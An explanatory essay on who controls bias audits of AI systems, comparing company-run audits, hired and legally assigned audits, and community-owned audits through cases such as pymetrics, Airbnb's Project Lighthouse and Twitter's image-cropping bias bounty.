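# Who owns bias audits of AI systems: companies, affected communities and independent auditors

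## What a bias audit is and what owning one involves

A bias audit is a systematic test of a named AI system for unequal or demeaning treatment of groups of people, done to hold someone to account. The system might rank job applicants, match faces, place advertisements or write text. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) recounts an early case from 2013, in which the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 racially associated names. Ads suggesting an arrest record were far more likely to appear beside Black-sounding names than beside white-sounding ones.

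Sweeney tested Google's ad service from the outside. Many later audits began with companies testing their own products, hiring consultants to test them, or needing an audit before they could use certain hiring software, as New York City's Local Law 144 requires. The arrangement determines who chooses the test, who defines harm and who learns the results. Owning an audit means holding those powers, which can be divided among several parties.

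### What counts as an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment that compares an identified target with stated expectations and aims at accountability, whether or not the auditor says so. Training a toy model and measuring its fairness doesn't count as an audit, because there is no real target. A paper that studies fairness in the abstract doesn't count either, because it examines nobody's conduct and so doesn't aim at accountability. To be independent, auditors only need to work separately from the team that engineered the system, so a distinct unit inside the same company can qualify.

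Other writers define audits differently. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent MIT Press book that defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system. That definition doesn't require independence, so a company's self-assessment would count. Diakopoulos prefers to call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, reserve the word "audit" for examinations in which the auditor has formal access to the system, which would exclude Sweeney's study.

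A practical reason to count company self-assessments as audits is that excluding them would leave out most of what companies know about their own systems. Developers did most of the evaluation of proprietary systems in-house as of early 2024, when Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) surveyed the practice in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

### Who the auditor is

The usual way to sort audits is by the auditor's tie to the audited company, meaning the developer, platform or employer whose system is under test. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, use three classes:

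- In a first-party audit the company's own staff do the work. Microsoft, Google and Twitter have all had teams for this.
- In a second-party audit the company hires and pays an outside firm. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, on these terms.
- In a third-party audit the auditor has no contract with the company. The news organisation ProPublica worked this way when it showed that a score for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

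Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that regulators can also be third-party auditors. So can non-profits that the company has not hired.

Researchers define these labels differently. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) follow an older convention from other industries, in which a second-party audit is one by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking software it is buying. Their example of a third-party audit is the human rights assessment in Myanmar that Facebook commissioned from a non-profit, which would be second-party under Costanza-Chock's scheme. They add that oversight by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit. Birhane and colleagues use a different pair of terms and call anyone with a contract an "internal" auditor, including hired firms.

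Companies have an interest in what their audits are called. The hiring-software firm pymetrics paid for an audit of its product, several of its employees co-authored the study, and the firm then marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that many members of the research community where the study had appeared objected in an open letter. Readers therefore learn very little from the phrase "independent audit" unless they also know who chose the auditor and who paid.

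### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. Inside access is any access beyond that, whether to the audited company's model, code, data, logs or staff. Casper and colleagues divide it into three kinds. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its words. White-box access exposes the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and lets the auditor retrain it to look for dormant behaviour. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests.

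Black-box tests can show a disparity without revealing its cause. Sweeney's results could equally mean that Google deliberately aimed the arrest ads at Black-sounding names or that the system learned the pattern from users' searches and clicks. These causes call for different remedies. Black-box tests are also easier to game, since a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

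Auditors with inside access often see only part of a system. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the hiring service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. The agency supplied about 497,000 records covering five years, but neither the auditor nor the agency could see the vendor's matching and ranking logic. The audit could therefore measure gaps between groups, but could not determine how much of each gap came from the platform, the analysts' judgement or the mix of people who had registered.

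### Seven powers

Ownership of an audit consists of seven powers: to commission it, to pay for it, to set its scope and rubric, to hold the data, to run the tests, to publish the result, and to order a remedy or take the system out of use. The rubric is the set of scoring rules for which harms count and how severe they are. Raji and colleagues compared audit regimes in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that they differ on roughly these points: how the target and scope are set, who selects and pays the auditor, what access the auditor can demand, and what has to happen afterwards.

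The table shows who holds each power in four typical arrangements. In a legally assigned audit, a public authority, not the company, picks the auditor. In a community-owned audit, an affected community (the people who bear the system's errors or harms) sets the scope and the criteria for harm, and controls data handling and publication.

| Power | Company's internal audit | Hired audit | Legally assigned audit | Community-owned audit |
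|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Company | Company | Law or regulator | Community |
| Paying | Company | Company | Public funds, or the company on terms it does not set | Community or its funders |
| Scope and rubric | Company | Company, by contract with the auditor | Law or regulator | Community |
| Holding data | Company | Company, which shares what it chooses | Company, which must open its records to the auditor | Community for what it collects; company for everything else |
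| Running tests | Company staff | Hired firm | Assigned auditor | Community members or experts they choose |
| Publishing | Company | Company, or the auditor if the contract allows | Law or regulator | Community |
| Remedy or withdrawal | Company | Company | Regulator or court | Company, unless a regulator or court steps in |

Hiring an outside firm is certain to transfer only one power, running the tests. HireVue, for instance, put ORCAA's final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting its contents. Community ownership is weakest in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, because a community can own every stage of an audit up to the finding and still have no means of changing the system.

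Taking part in an audit is also different from owning it. In a participatory audit, affected people contribute, perhaps by reporting harms or trying out the system, but a company can run such an audit and still keep all seven powers.

Real audits combine features from more than one column. A European Union research project with no stake in the software funded the Barcelona audit, on conditions that restricted it to bias and fairness. Galdón-Clavell had also identified privacy and governance as possible risks but did not measure them, so the funder's conditions limited what the public would learn about the software.

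A study of pymetrics from the same year divided the powers differently. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications from the company under an agreement that gave it no right to edit, restrict or veto the research. The researchers controlled the questions, analysis and findings. The company decided whether to provide any data, set an end date for access, and kept its proprietary information under non-disclosure terms. Listing these powers describes the study better than any of the audit labels, because the contract meant it was not strictly a third-party audit, and nobody had hired the researchers to do it, as a second-party audit would require.

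Independence can also be a matter of degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), a paper on audits of AI agents, grades it from 0 to 3 on three axes: who controls the auditor, whether an AI auditor shares components with the system under test, and whether the audited company or its suppliers could have altered the evidence unnoticed. For control, self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, a separate organisation paid by the audited company scores 2, and an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, scores 3. These control grades are useful for comparing auditors, but they don't cover the audit's scope or whether its results are published. An auditor who scores 3 can still receive a brief so narrow that the audit can find little.

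### How scope can settle the result

Hiring audits rely heavily on the impact ratio. The *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), from New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defines it as the selection rate for one group divided by the selection rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. United States guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, which is known as the four-fifths rule. Investigators normally also check whether the gap is too large to be chance. A ratio below 0.8 calls for further scrutiny but does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination. Galdón-Clavell notes that European Union and Spanish law have no equivalent number.

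The ratio is attractive, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), because an auditor can compute it without "true labels". The auditor needs to know who applied and who got through, but not who would have done the job well. But equal ratios do not show that the tool judged anybody's qualifications accurately or treated individuals fairly.

There is a second difficulty, which matters more for ownership. Suppose a company uses one tool to fill two jobs (the figures are invented):

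| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 0.67 (women) |
| Job B | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Both jobs pooled | 60 of 200 (30%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.86 (men) |

For job A, women are selected at a clearly lower rate than men, and the ratio falls well below 0.8. For job B, the rates are equal. When the two jobs are pooled, women come out ahead, 35% to 30%, and no ratio falls below the threshold. This happens because three quarters of the women applied for job A, which took 45% of its applicants, while three quarters of the men applied for job B, which took 20%. The pooled rates mostly reflect that difference, which outweighs women's disadvantage in job A. This is a form of Simpson's paradox.

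Every number in the table is correct, but an auditor asked to test the tool across all jobs would truthfully report a pass, while one asked to test each job would truthfully report a problem. Whoever sets the audit's scope can therefore determine its result before the auditor sees the data.

The pymetrics records show the same thing at scale. With all positions pooled, the company's models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the ratio for every other racial group was also above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position that had enough data and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of them. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published the pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

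Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling is a misreading of the American guidelines, which apply to each job separately. They give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose totals might balance perfectly. Their argument is convincing because a person rejected for one job isn't helped when others succeed in applying for a different one. But New York's rule allows an audit to use data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of that data.

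Testing each job separately requires further choices. When an audit checks several hundred positions, some will cross the threshold for adverse impact by chance. A statistical correction for this reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The researchers also excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and about 60% of the data had no race recorded. They expect that their figures understate the problem. Someone has to make such decisions in any audit, and most readers of a summary will never learn about them.

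The Barcelona audit found gaps between women and men when it broke the results down by hiring stage, pay and working hours. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. At the earlier shortlisting stage, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 1.01 for jobs paying under €15,000, 0.79 for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, and 0.76 for full-time posts. Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications, so these figures show unequal outcomes but not their cause. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of the men's rate, but there were only 285 such entries. New York's rule lets an auditor exclude from the ratio calculations any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and a similar rule could have excluded this finding.

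### Harms that a ratio does not measure

The discussion so far concerns allocation, meaning who gets the job, the loan or the interview. AI systems can also harm people by how they portray them. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of representational harm in the output of language models. Stereotyping treats the members of a group as sharing a trait that sets them apart from everyone else, and that trait then marks who really belongs. Demeaning sets a group apart in order to lower its status. Erasure denies or minimizes real differences, as in the sentence "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing".

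These have no selection rate, because nobody has applied for anything. An auditor can count stereotyping sentences and compare the counts between groups, but only after someone has decided which sentences are stereotypes, and people disagree about that. Some definitions cover only negative generalisations. The taxonomy by Corvi and colleagues also includes flattering ones, such as the idea of Asian Americans as a "model minority". A chatbot whose only stereotypes were flattering would pass under the narrower definition and fail under the broader one. Corvi and colleagues all worked at Microsoft Research, so a large developer's own staff wrote one of the more careful rubrics available.

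Erasure is the hardest to score, since the evidence is something missing. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, list what an auditor must specify before claiming it:

- the target, meaning who or what has gone missing;
- the output under examination;
- the knowledge that the output ought to reflect;
- the background conditions, meaning the social or historical patterns that the system ought not to repeat;
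- a better alternative output, which repeats those patterns less;
- the way in which the actual output plays down the target by comparison.

A meeting summary might leave out one employee's contribution. If the transcript never mentioned the contribution, the summary didn't erase it. If the transcript did mention it, the omission might be ordinary shortening, or it might repeat a habit of overlooking people like that employee. To tell which, the auditor has to know the habit exists and judge that it matters.

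Leaving one group out of a text can harm a different group. Liu and colleagues give the example of writing about colonial history that omits the colonising states, which harms Indigenous communities by shifting responsibility onto them. A rubric that only counts how often each group appears would miss this harm. Knowledge of such harms is central to the argument for letting affected communities write the rubric.

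## The case for audits run by the company

The case for company-run audits also rests on the auditor's knowledge, but more of the system than of the harm. A company's engineers built the product, can read its logs and code, and can change it themselves if they find a disparity, while an outsider has to persuade someone else to act.

A large part of the argument is that employees can test a product before anyone uses it, while management can still cancel it. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside audits tend to come after launch, when a system has already affected people. Employees can also look for causes. Google's engineers, for instance, could have checked the targeting settings and click records behind the arrest ads that Sweeney found. And employees can do this without giving users' personal data to outsiders, which matters when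 measuring a racial gap means knowing or guessing people's race.

### Five stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues, eight of whom worked at Google, give the fullest account of how such an audit should run. In their version, a team of employees from outside the product team checks a planned system against the company's declared principles. The paper uses the example of an imaginary consultancy with two clients, one that wants software to screen reports of child abuse and another that wants a photo booth that takes the picture when people smile.

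In the **scoping** stage, the auditors read the product proposal and write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its likely social impact. They hardly examine the system itself. Outsiders seldom know that a product is planned, so they miss the stage when it is easiest to ask whether anyone should build it. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and marginalised groups to take part in this review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

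In the **mapping** stage, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and interview them. They also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail. A false alarm from the child abuse software could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. The photo booth might not work for autistic people, or for people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common. Outsiders lack the interviews, which could reveal value judgements that an error rate doesn't explain, such as a decision to tolerate more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases.

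**Artifact collection** means gathering records of the system's design, a "model card" describing how the model performs and what it is for, and a "datasheet" describing the training data. If documents are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them. The datasheet for the photo booth shows that only about 22% of the faces in the training data belong to people over 45. An outsider might discover that the booth works badly for older customers, but would have to guess why.

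A study of X, formerly Twitter, suggests how much outsiders miss in these two stages. X has published a large part of the code that chooses posts for its users. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) worked backwards from the finished timeline through this repository of about 615,000 lines. They reached 13 dead ends, where running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. They compare their list of dead ends to what mapping and artifact collection would produce without access to engineers and private settings. An auditor employed by X could presumably have asked colleagues about the missing parts.

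During **testing**, the auditors try to make the system fail, using the earlier list of possible failures to choose their inputs. They then rank the risks by likelihood and severity. Insiders have the smallest advantage at this stage, since anyone can probe a released product. But outsiders can't normally probe an unreleased one, and they lack the interviews and design records that would help them decide where to look.

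In the last stage, **reflection**, auditors and engineers compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan to reduce the risks. The photo booth's developers might retrain the model on more varied faces or leave the smile trigger off by default. The developers of the child abuse screening tool might abandon it. The auditors file a record of the whole process so that people can later trace who made each decision. Outsiders can recommend the same remedies, but they don't take part in deciding whether to adopt them.

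The framework is a proposal illustrated with invented clients, so it isn't evidence that companies using it fix more problems. It also leaves the company to decide how close to equal performance is close enough. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that engineers will want to know this, but they don't give a number.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb's measurement of racial gaps in booking is a good test of the argument because it needed data that only the company had. Black guests had described, often under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack, how hosts turned them away. In 2016 Airbnb commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former American Civil Liberties Union attorney, and in 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse to measure the problem in the United States. Much of what Lighthouse measures is host behaviour, so it audits the platform and its rules more than any one model.

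Airbnb chose to measure perceived race, on the reasoning that a host discriminates according to what the host sees. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe the procedure:

1. An Airbnb data scientist counts each guest's accepted and rejected requests. Software then blurs or removes unusual counts until every remaining combination belongs to at least a minimum number of guests, and replaces account numbers with random ones. This property is called k-anonymity, where k is the minimum.
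2. Airbnb sends the guests' first names and profile photos to an outside partner, encrypted so that only the partner can read them.
3. People at the partner, not software, record the race that each name and photo suggests to them.
4. The partner returns the labels with the random numbers. Airbnb attaches the labels to the blurred counts, deletes the random numbers, and deletes the finished dataset after 30 days.

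Airbnb also changes some labels at random before storing them. If every guest with one acceptance and two rejections had the label "white", anyone who knew that a guest had this booking record could work out the guest's label, even if the data contained no names. The changes ensure that each set of identical records contains at least two different labels.

Anonymising the data makes the measurements less precise. In simulations, Basu and colleagues found that moderate settings raised the smallest effect an experiment could reliably detect by up to 20%. Larger samples could offset this. Their outside reviewers included Sweeney and Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audited HireVue. The partner works under Airbnb's confidentiality agreement, and American users are included unless they opt out.

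The design supports the claim that a company can study race without exposing its users. But it protects them largely by preventing the company from linking a race label to an account, and the labelling had to happen outside the company. This weakens the argument that audits must stay in-house to protect privacy.

The latest figures come from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update*. The "booking success rate" is the share of attempts to reserve a home that end in a confirmed booking.

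| Perceived race of guest | 2021 | 2023 | Gap to white guests, 2021 | Gap to white guests, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% | – | – |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% | 0.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

Airbnb's results would have passed an impact-ratio test in both years. In 2021 the ratio for Black guests was 0.97, far above the four-fifths threshold. Airbnb still treated the gap as a problem, and Fortune (2022) quotes Janaye Ingram, who directed the company's work with community partners, calling it "unacceptable". This is the case for company audits at its best, since a team with a sample of 750,000 reservation requests can detect and care about a difference too small to fail a legal rule of thumb.

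Airbnb says that the gap between Black and white guests was nearly cut in half, which is true in percentage points. In 2021, 8.6% of Black guests' booking attempts failed, compared with 5.9% of white guests' attempts, so a Black guest's attempt was about 46% more likely to fail. In 2023 the failure rates were 5.2% and 3.8%, so a Black guest's attempt was still about 37% more likely to fail. The gap fell from 2.7 points to 1.4, but it would have fallen to about 1.7 even if the 46% figure had not changed, because fewer bookings failed overall. Most of the improvement therefore came from booking getting easier for everybody. Black guests benefited from that, but their relative disadvantage shrank much less than the gap in percentage points.

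The measure also includes bookings made through Instant Book, which confirms eligible guests without asking the host and accounts for most reservations. Including these bookings probably makes the gap look smaller than it is for requests that hosts decide.

Inside access helped most in finding causes. Airbnb had hidden guests' photos until a host accepted the booking since 2018, but it found that this had removed only about a fifth of the gap between Black and white guests. It also found that Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews, and that guests without reviews were less likely to succeed in booking. Some hosts limited Instant Book to guests whom every past host had recommended. In November 2022 Airbnb loosened its requirements for a good track record, which it expected to open Instant Book to at least 5 million more people. It also let people travelling with the person who booked receive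 reviews, and made pending requests more prominent so that hosts left fewer unanswered.

An outsider sending test requests could have found the gap, but would have struggled to trace it to reviews and could not have changed the rules. Airbnb credits the changes with part of the improvement, but hasn't said how much each one contributed.

Civil-rights groups influenced the project. Rashad Robinson, then president of the racial justice organisation Color Of Change, said the group had "negotiated" Lighthouse. Airbnb also lists the NAACP, the League of United Latin American Citizens and the National Action Network among its partners. These groups advise the company and can criticise it in public, but Airbnb decides what to measure and when to release the results. In September 2026, the newest report on Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) page still gave figures for 2023.

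Individual complaints have continued. In July 2026, *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent* (Michelle, 2026) reported on a Black woman's discrimination suit against the company and a property owner in Georgia. Lighthouse cannot help settle a case like this because Airbnb designed it so that nobody could connect perceived race to a particular guest.

### How companies bring in users

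Company staff have blind spots, and many are aware of them. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had tried involving users in tests for harmful behaviour. The practitioners had used methods ranging from single interviews and focus groups to large crowdsourcing exercises. They wanted to learn how harms felt to the people affected and to find problems that their own teams had missed. They also wanted evidence from users to help them argue for fairness work inside their companies, which suggests that internal auditors may have little authority.

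The practitioners struggled to recruit people with the relevant experience. They also worried about how much instruction to give, since too little produced unfocused reports and too much led users to repeat the team's own assumptions. Combining the answers was also difficult, because a majority vote can discard the findings the company was looking for. For example, nine testers may see nothing wrong with an output that insults a group the tenth belongs to.

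Deng and colleagues worked with the practitioners on two designs for a user audit. In one, developers set the tasks and guide the testers. In the other, users take the lead in deciding what to investigate. In both designs, the reports go to the company's product team, so even the user-led audit is participatory rather than community-owned. The practitioners described further obstacles from higher up in their companies, including fear of bad publicity, concerns about privacy and law, and a focus on profit that left small groups a low priority.

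A bias bounty opens the search for bias to more people. It borrows from computer security, where companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. The organiser chooses the system, publishes a rubric and sets a deadline. Entrants submit evidence of harm, judges score it, and the best entries win money. The organiser hands over some of the testing and often some control over publication, but still sets the scope and the rubric and decides what to fix.

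### Twitter's image-cropping bounty

Twitter ran the first known bias bounty in 2021, on software that cropped photos for its timeline. A "saliency" model predicted where in a picture people would look first, and the software cropped the image around that point. In 2020, users had complained that the software favoured white faces over Black ones.

Twitter had already tested the model before release, with full access to it, and still missed what its users noticed. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* describes the trials. Staff put two faces into one image in random order and recorded which face contained the model's highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each pair of demographic groups and found no racial or gender bias.

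A second internal analysis, published in May 2021, did find differences. According to REVOLT's *Twitter reveals image-cropping algorithm was biased toward white people and women* (2021), the model departed from equal treatment by about 8% in favour of women over men and 4% in favour of white over Black faces. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team that did the analysis, concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. That month Twitter began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped on phones.

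The bounty came afterwards. Chowdhury had thought of it at the hacking conference DEF CON, and Tech Brew (2021) reports that Twitter's chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, approved it. Twitter (2021) released the model and the cropping code, and gave entrants from July 30 to August 6 to find harms that its own analysis had missed. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for security bounties, could enter. Four judges helped review the entries.

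Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, describe the rubric. Entrants first classified a harm as unintentional, meaning that it arose from ordinary photos, or intentional, meaning that somebody had doctored an image to cause it. Unintentional harms earned more points. Within each class, denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more than reputational, psychological or economic harm. The judges then multiplied the score according to several factors:

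- how severe the damage was, and whether the entrant had measured it across more than one aspect of identity;
- how many users it affected;
- how likely it was, for unintentional harms, or how easy to cause, for intentional ones;
- how well the entrant had justified the method and demonstrated the risk, and how creative the entry was.

Entrants recommended a score for their own work and supplied the code needed to reproduce it.

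The prizes totalled $7,000. Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student, won the first prize of $3,500 by altering faces and watching how the model's scores changed. The Next Web (2021) reports that the model gave higher scores to slim, young and lighter-skinned faces. The company HALT AI won the second prize of $1,000 for showing that the software disadvantaged elderly and disabled people. Roya Pakzad won the third prize of $500 for using bilingual memes to show that the software favoured Latin script over Arabic, as 9to5Mac reported. Two further awards of $1,000 each went to the "most innovative" entry, which found that the software favoured emoji with lighter skin, and to an anonymous entrant for the "most generalizable" entry.

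These results are impressive for a week's work and a small sum. The company's published analysis had concentrated on race and gender, while the entrants also found problems with age, disability, body shape and language. Twitter concluded that it couldn't solve such problems alone. But it had begun its main change to the product in May, before the contest, so the bounty is stronger evidence that outsiders find additional problems than that companies then fix them.

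Kucenko and colleagues collect several complaints about the contest, in which about 25 entrants received nothing. The Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit campaigning against AI harms, noted that Twitter hadn't rewarded the users who first raised the problem or published the winners' scores. It also objected that giving extra points for harms affecting more people discouraged entrants from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people. This seems the most serious objection, because the rubric affects what people look for. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the non-profit AlgorithmWatch thought the cropping software relatively unimportant compared with the systems that rank posts and target advertisements, which stayed closed.

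Some harms also appeared in neither the internal analysis nor the prize list. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley (2021) tested cropping software on full-length photographs of women standing in front of logo-covered backdrops. They found that Twitter's software often produced crops resembling a "male gaze", centred on the woman's body.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company laid off nearly all of the META team within days. Twitter, now X, has not held another public bias bounty. Before the layoffs, Chowdhury and other organisers had set up a non-profit called Bias Buccaneers, whose first contest involved companies including Microsoft and Twitter. Chowdhury later led another non-profit, Humane Intelligence, which ran bounties with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

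### How many bias bounties exist

Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found five programmes, all run by organisations in the United States.

| Organiser and first year | Task | Who could enter | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Find harms in its image-cropping software | Anyone with a HackerOne account | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age | No known restrictions | $16,000 |
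| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Find bias in an open-source language model | Members of the public based in the US | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Find bias in customers' models | Security researchers the firm trusts | Depends on the bias found |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Several contests, on harmful chatbot answers, extremist images and tree planting | Mostly open; one contest required entrants to be 18 and sign a data waiver | About $10,000 per contest |

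The count of five is generous, because Bugcrowd's programme is private and several of the non-profits' contests asked people to build a model or improve a dataset. That work is useful, but it doesn't hold anybody to account for an existing system. Twitter is the only company in the survey that opened its own product to a public contest.

Bounties that are formally open to the public also haven't had a wide range of winners. The Department of Defense required no coding experience for its bounty, but a security professional won. Most winners of other bounties had technical backgrounds, often in AI. Participants in a workshop on queer people's experiences of AI saw a conflict of interest in companies running their own bounties and argued for community ownership.

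Companies have understandable reasons to hesitate over bounties. The AI scientist Lance Eliot, cited by Kucenko and colleagues, suggests that executives may see a bounty as an admission of bias and fear the publicity. Staff would have to check many weak reports, and a serious finding might mean rebuilding the product from new data. A company could protect itself by requiring non-disclosure agreements or admitting only experts, but either would remove much of the reason for asking the public.

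### Secrecy and goodwill

An obvious objection is that companies rarely publish their internal audits and that management can stop them at any time. Supporters concede much of this. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They present internal audits as one part of a larger system of checks. Murphy praised Airbnb but said that companies that find discrimination too often want to bury it "in secrecy".

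Companies reply that publication is risky and can make audits worse. A written finding that a product disadvantages a racial group may become evidence in a lawsuit, so publishing honest results could leave a careful company worse off than one that never ran an audit. An engineer will also more readily admit to having ignored older users if the only readers are colleagues who can fix the problem. The mapping stage depends on candid interviews, and would probably be harmed most if every transcript became public.

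The candour argument is a good reason to keep interviews and early drafts private, but a much weaker one for withholding the measured gap, the method or the list of fixes. Airbnb published its booking rates and a detailed account of its method without publishing guests' records, and Twitter released its analysis with the code. Raji and colleagues also expect internal audits to produce documents that outside auditors can use.

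The legal argument is stronger, but it implies that published audits are likely to show better results than average, because the companies with the worst results have the most to lose by publishing. Airbnb and Twitter are examples of what a willing company can do, but they don't show how often companies are willing. An outsider can't tell whether a silent company found nothing, found something bad or never tested.

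Even if legal risk were fully addressed, audits run by the company would still depend on its goodwill. No outside body required Twitter to hold its bounty, so nobody could require X to hold another. Airbnb can likewise decide whether to publish its next set of Lighthouse figures.

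## The case for audits owned by affected communities

Twitter's 2021 bounty disappointed some participants from Queer in AI, an organisation of queer AI researchers, who thought the rubric missed harms that queer people often experience. In 2022 they held a workshop to write a better rubric, and some participants made the more basic objection that a company shouldn't own the contest at all. In *Bound by the Bounty*, Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues (2023) describe the workshop and argue that affected communities should own audits of the systems that harm them. Such audits would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

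### The workshop

The workshop was part of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It had two three-hour sessions, one online and one in person, and participants formed nine teams of about three to five people. An organiser facilitated each team, and one member kept a record. The three online teams looked for what was missing from an existing list of AI harms or an earlier rubric. The six in-person teams chose an AI system, listed the ways it could harm queer people and tried to build a scoring scheme from the list.

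Afterwards the organisers used thematic analysis, a standard way of finding recurring ideas in text. Each researcher labelled the teams' notes separately. The group then sorted the labels into themes, re-sorting them until everyone agreed.

Harms came up most often. Seven teams discussed systems that misrepresent people's identities, for instance by keeping a person in a gender category that no longer fits. Six discussed the risks of taking part, both in AI systems and in bounties. Someone outed by a system may have to come out to the company to report it, and people who search for abusive output have to read it. Because of these risks, it matters who runs a bounty, even if the company is sincere, since the organiser decides what testers see and who reads their reports.

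Two teams discussed ownership and incentives. One didn't want "random tech companies to have ownership of this". The other listed reasons a company might avoid checking for bias: audits cost money, findings create legal risk, and queer users are too few to affect revenue much. It also wondered how entrants could know that the company hadn't chosen the test data to hide bias.

The first of these teams suggested that local youth centres could look after the data, while technology companies supplied "tooling, not governance". The company might then give access to its system and perhaps pay for the prizes. The community would decide whether to hold a bounty, and would write the rubric, judge the entries and control the reports. Dennler and colleagues expect organisers will often have to manage without the company's help.

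### Three arguments for community ownership

Dennler and colleagues' first argument is about incentives. A company that writes the rubric and judges the entries is assessing its own product, whereas a community wants to find the harms because its members suffer them. This is more persuasive about what each owner would look for than about how each would weigh the evidence. Both have a stake in the result, so a community may be tempted to score generously and a company to score strictly. The argument supports letting a community set the scope and write the rubric more than it supports making the community the only judge of whether a finding is valid.

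They also argue that ownership increases trust. A useful report to a bounty may reveal the sender's sexuality, gender history or health, and participants recalled that the dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with other companies. People will presumably disclose more to an organiser they trust, which gives the audit more evidence. But the company or regulator that has to act on the results must also believe them, and may see the community as an interested party.

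The third argument is that a community can prioritize people whom a larger audit would overlook, which would address the Algorithmic Justice League's objection to Twitter's rubric. In an invented example, a rubric multiplies the severity of a harm, from 1 to 10, by the number of people affected. A mild annoyance of severity 1 that affects a million users scores 1,000,000, while a flaw of severity 10 that outs 5,000 transgender users scores 50,000. The annoyance scores 20 times higher, although each of the 5,000 people suffered far more. If the platform has 10,000 transgender users, the flaw affected half of them, and a community could write a rubric that scored this share instead of the raw number.

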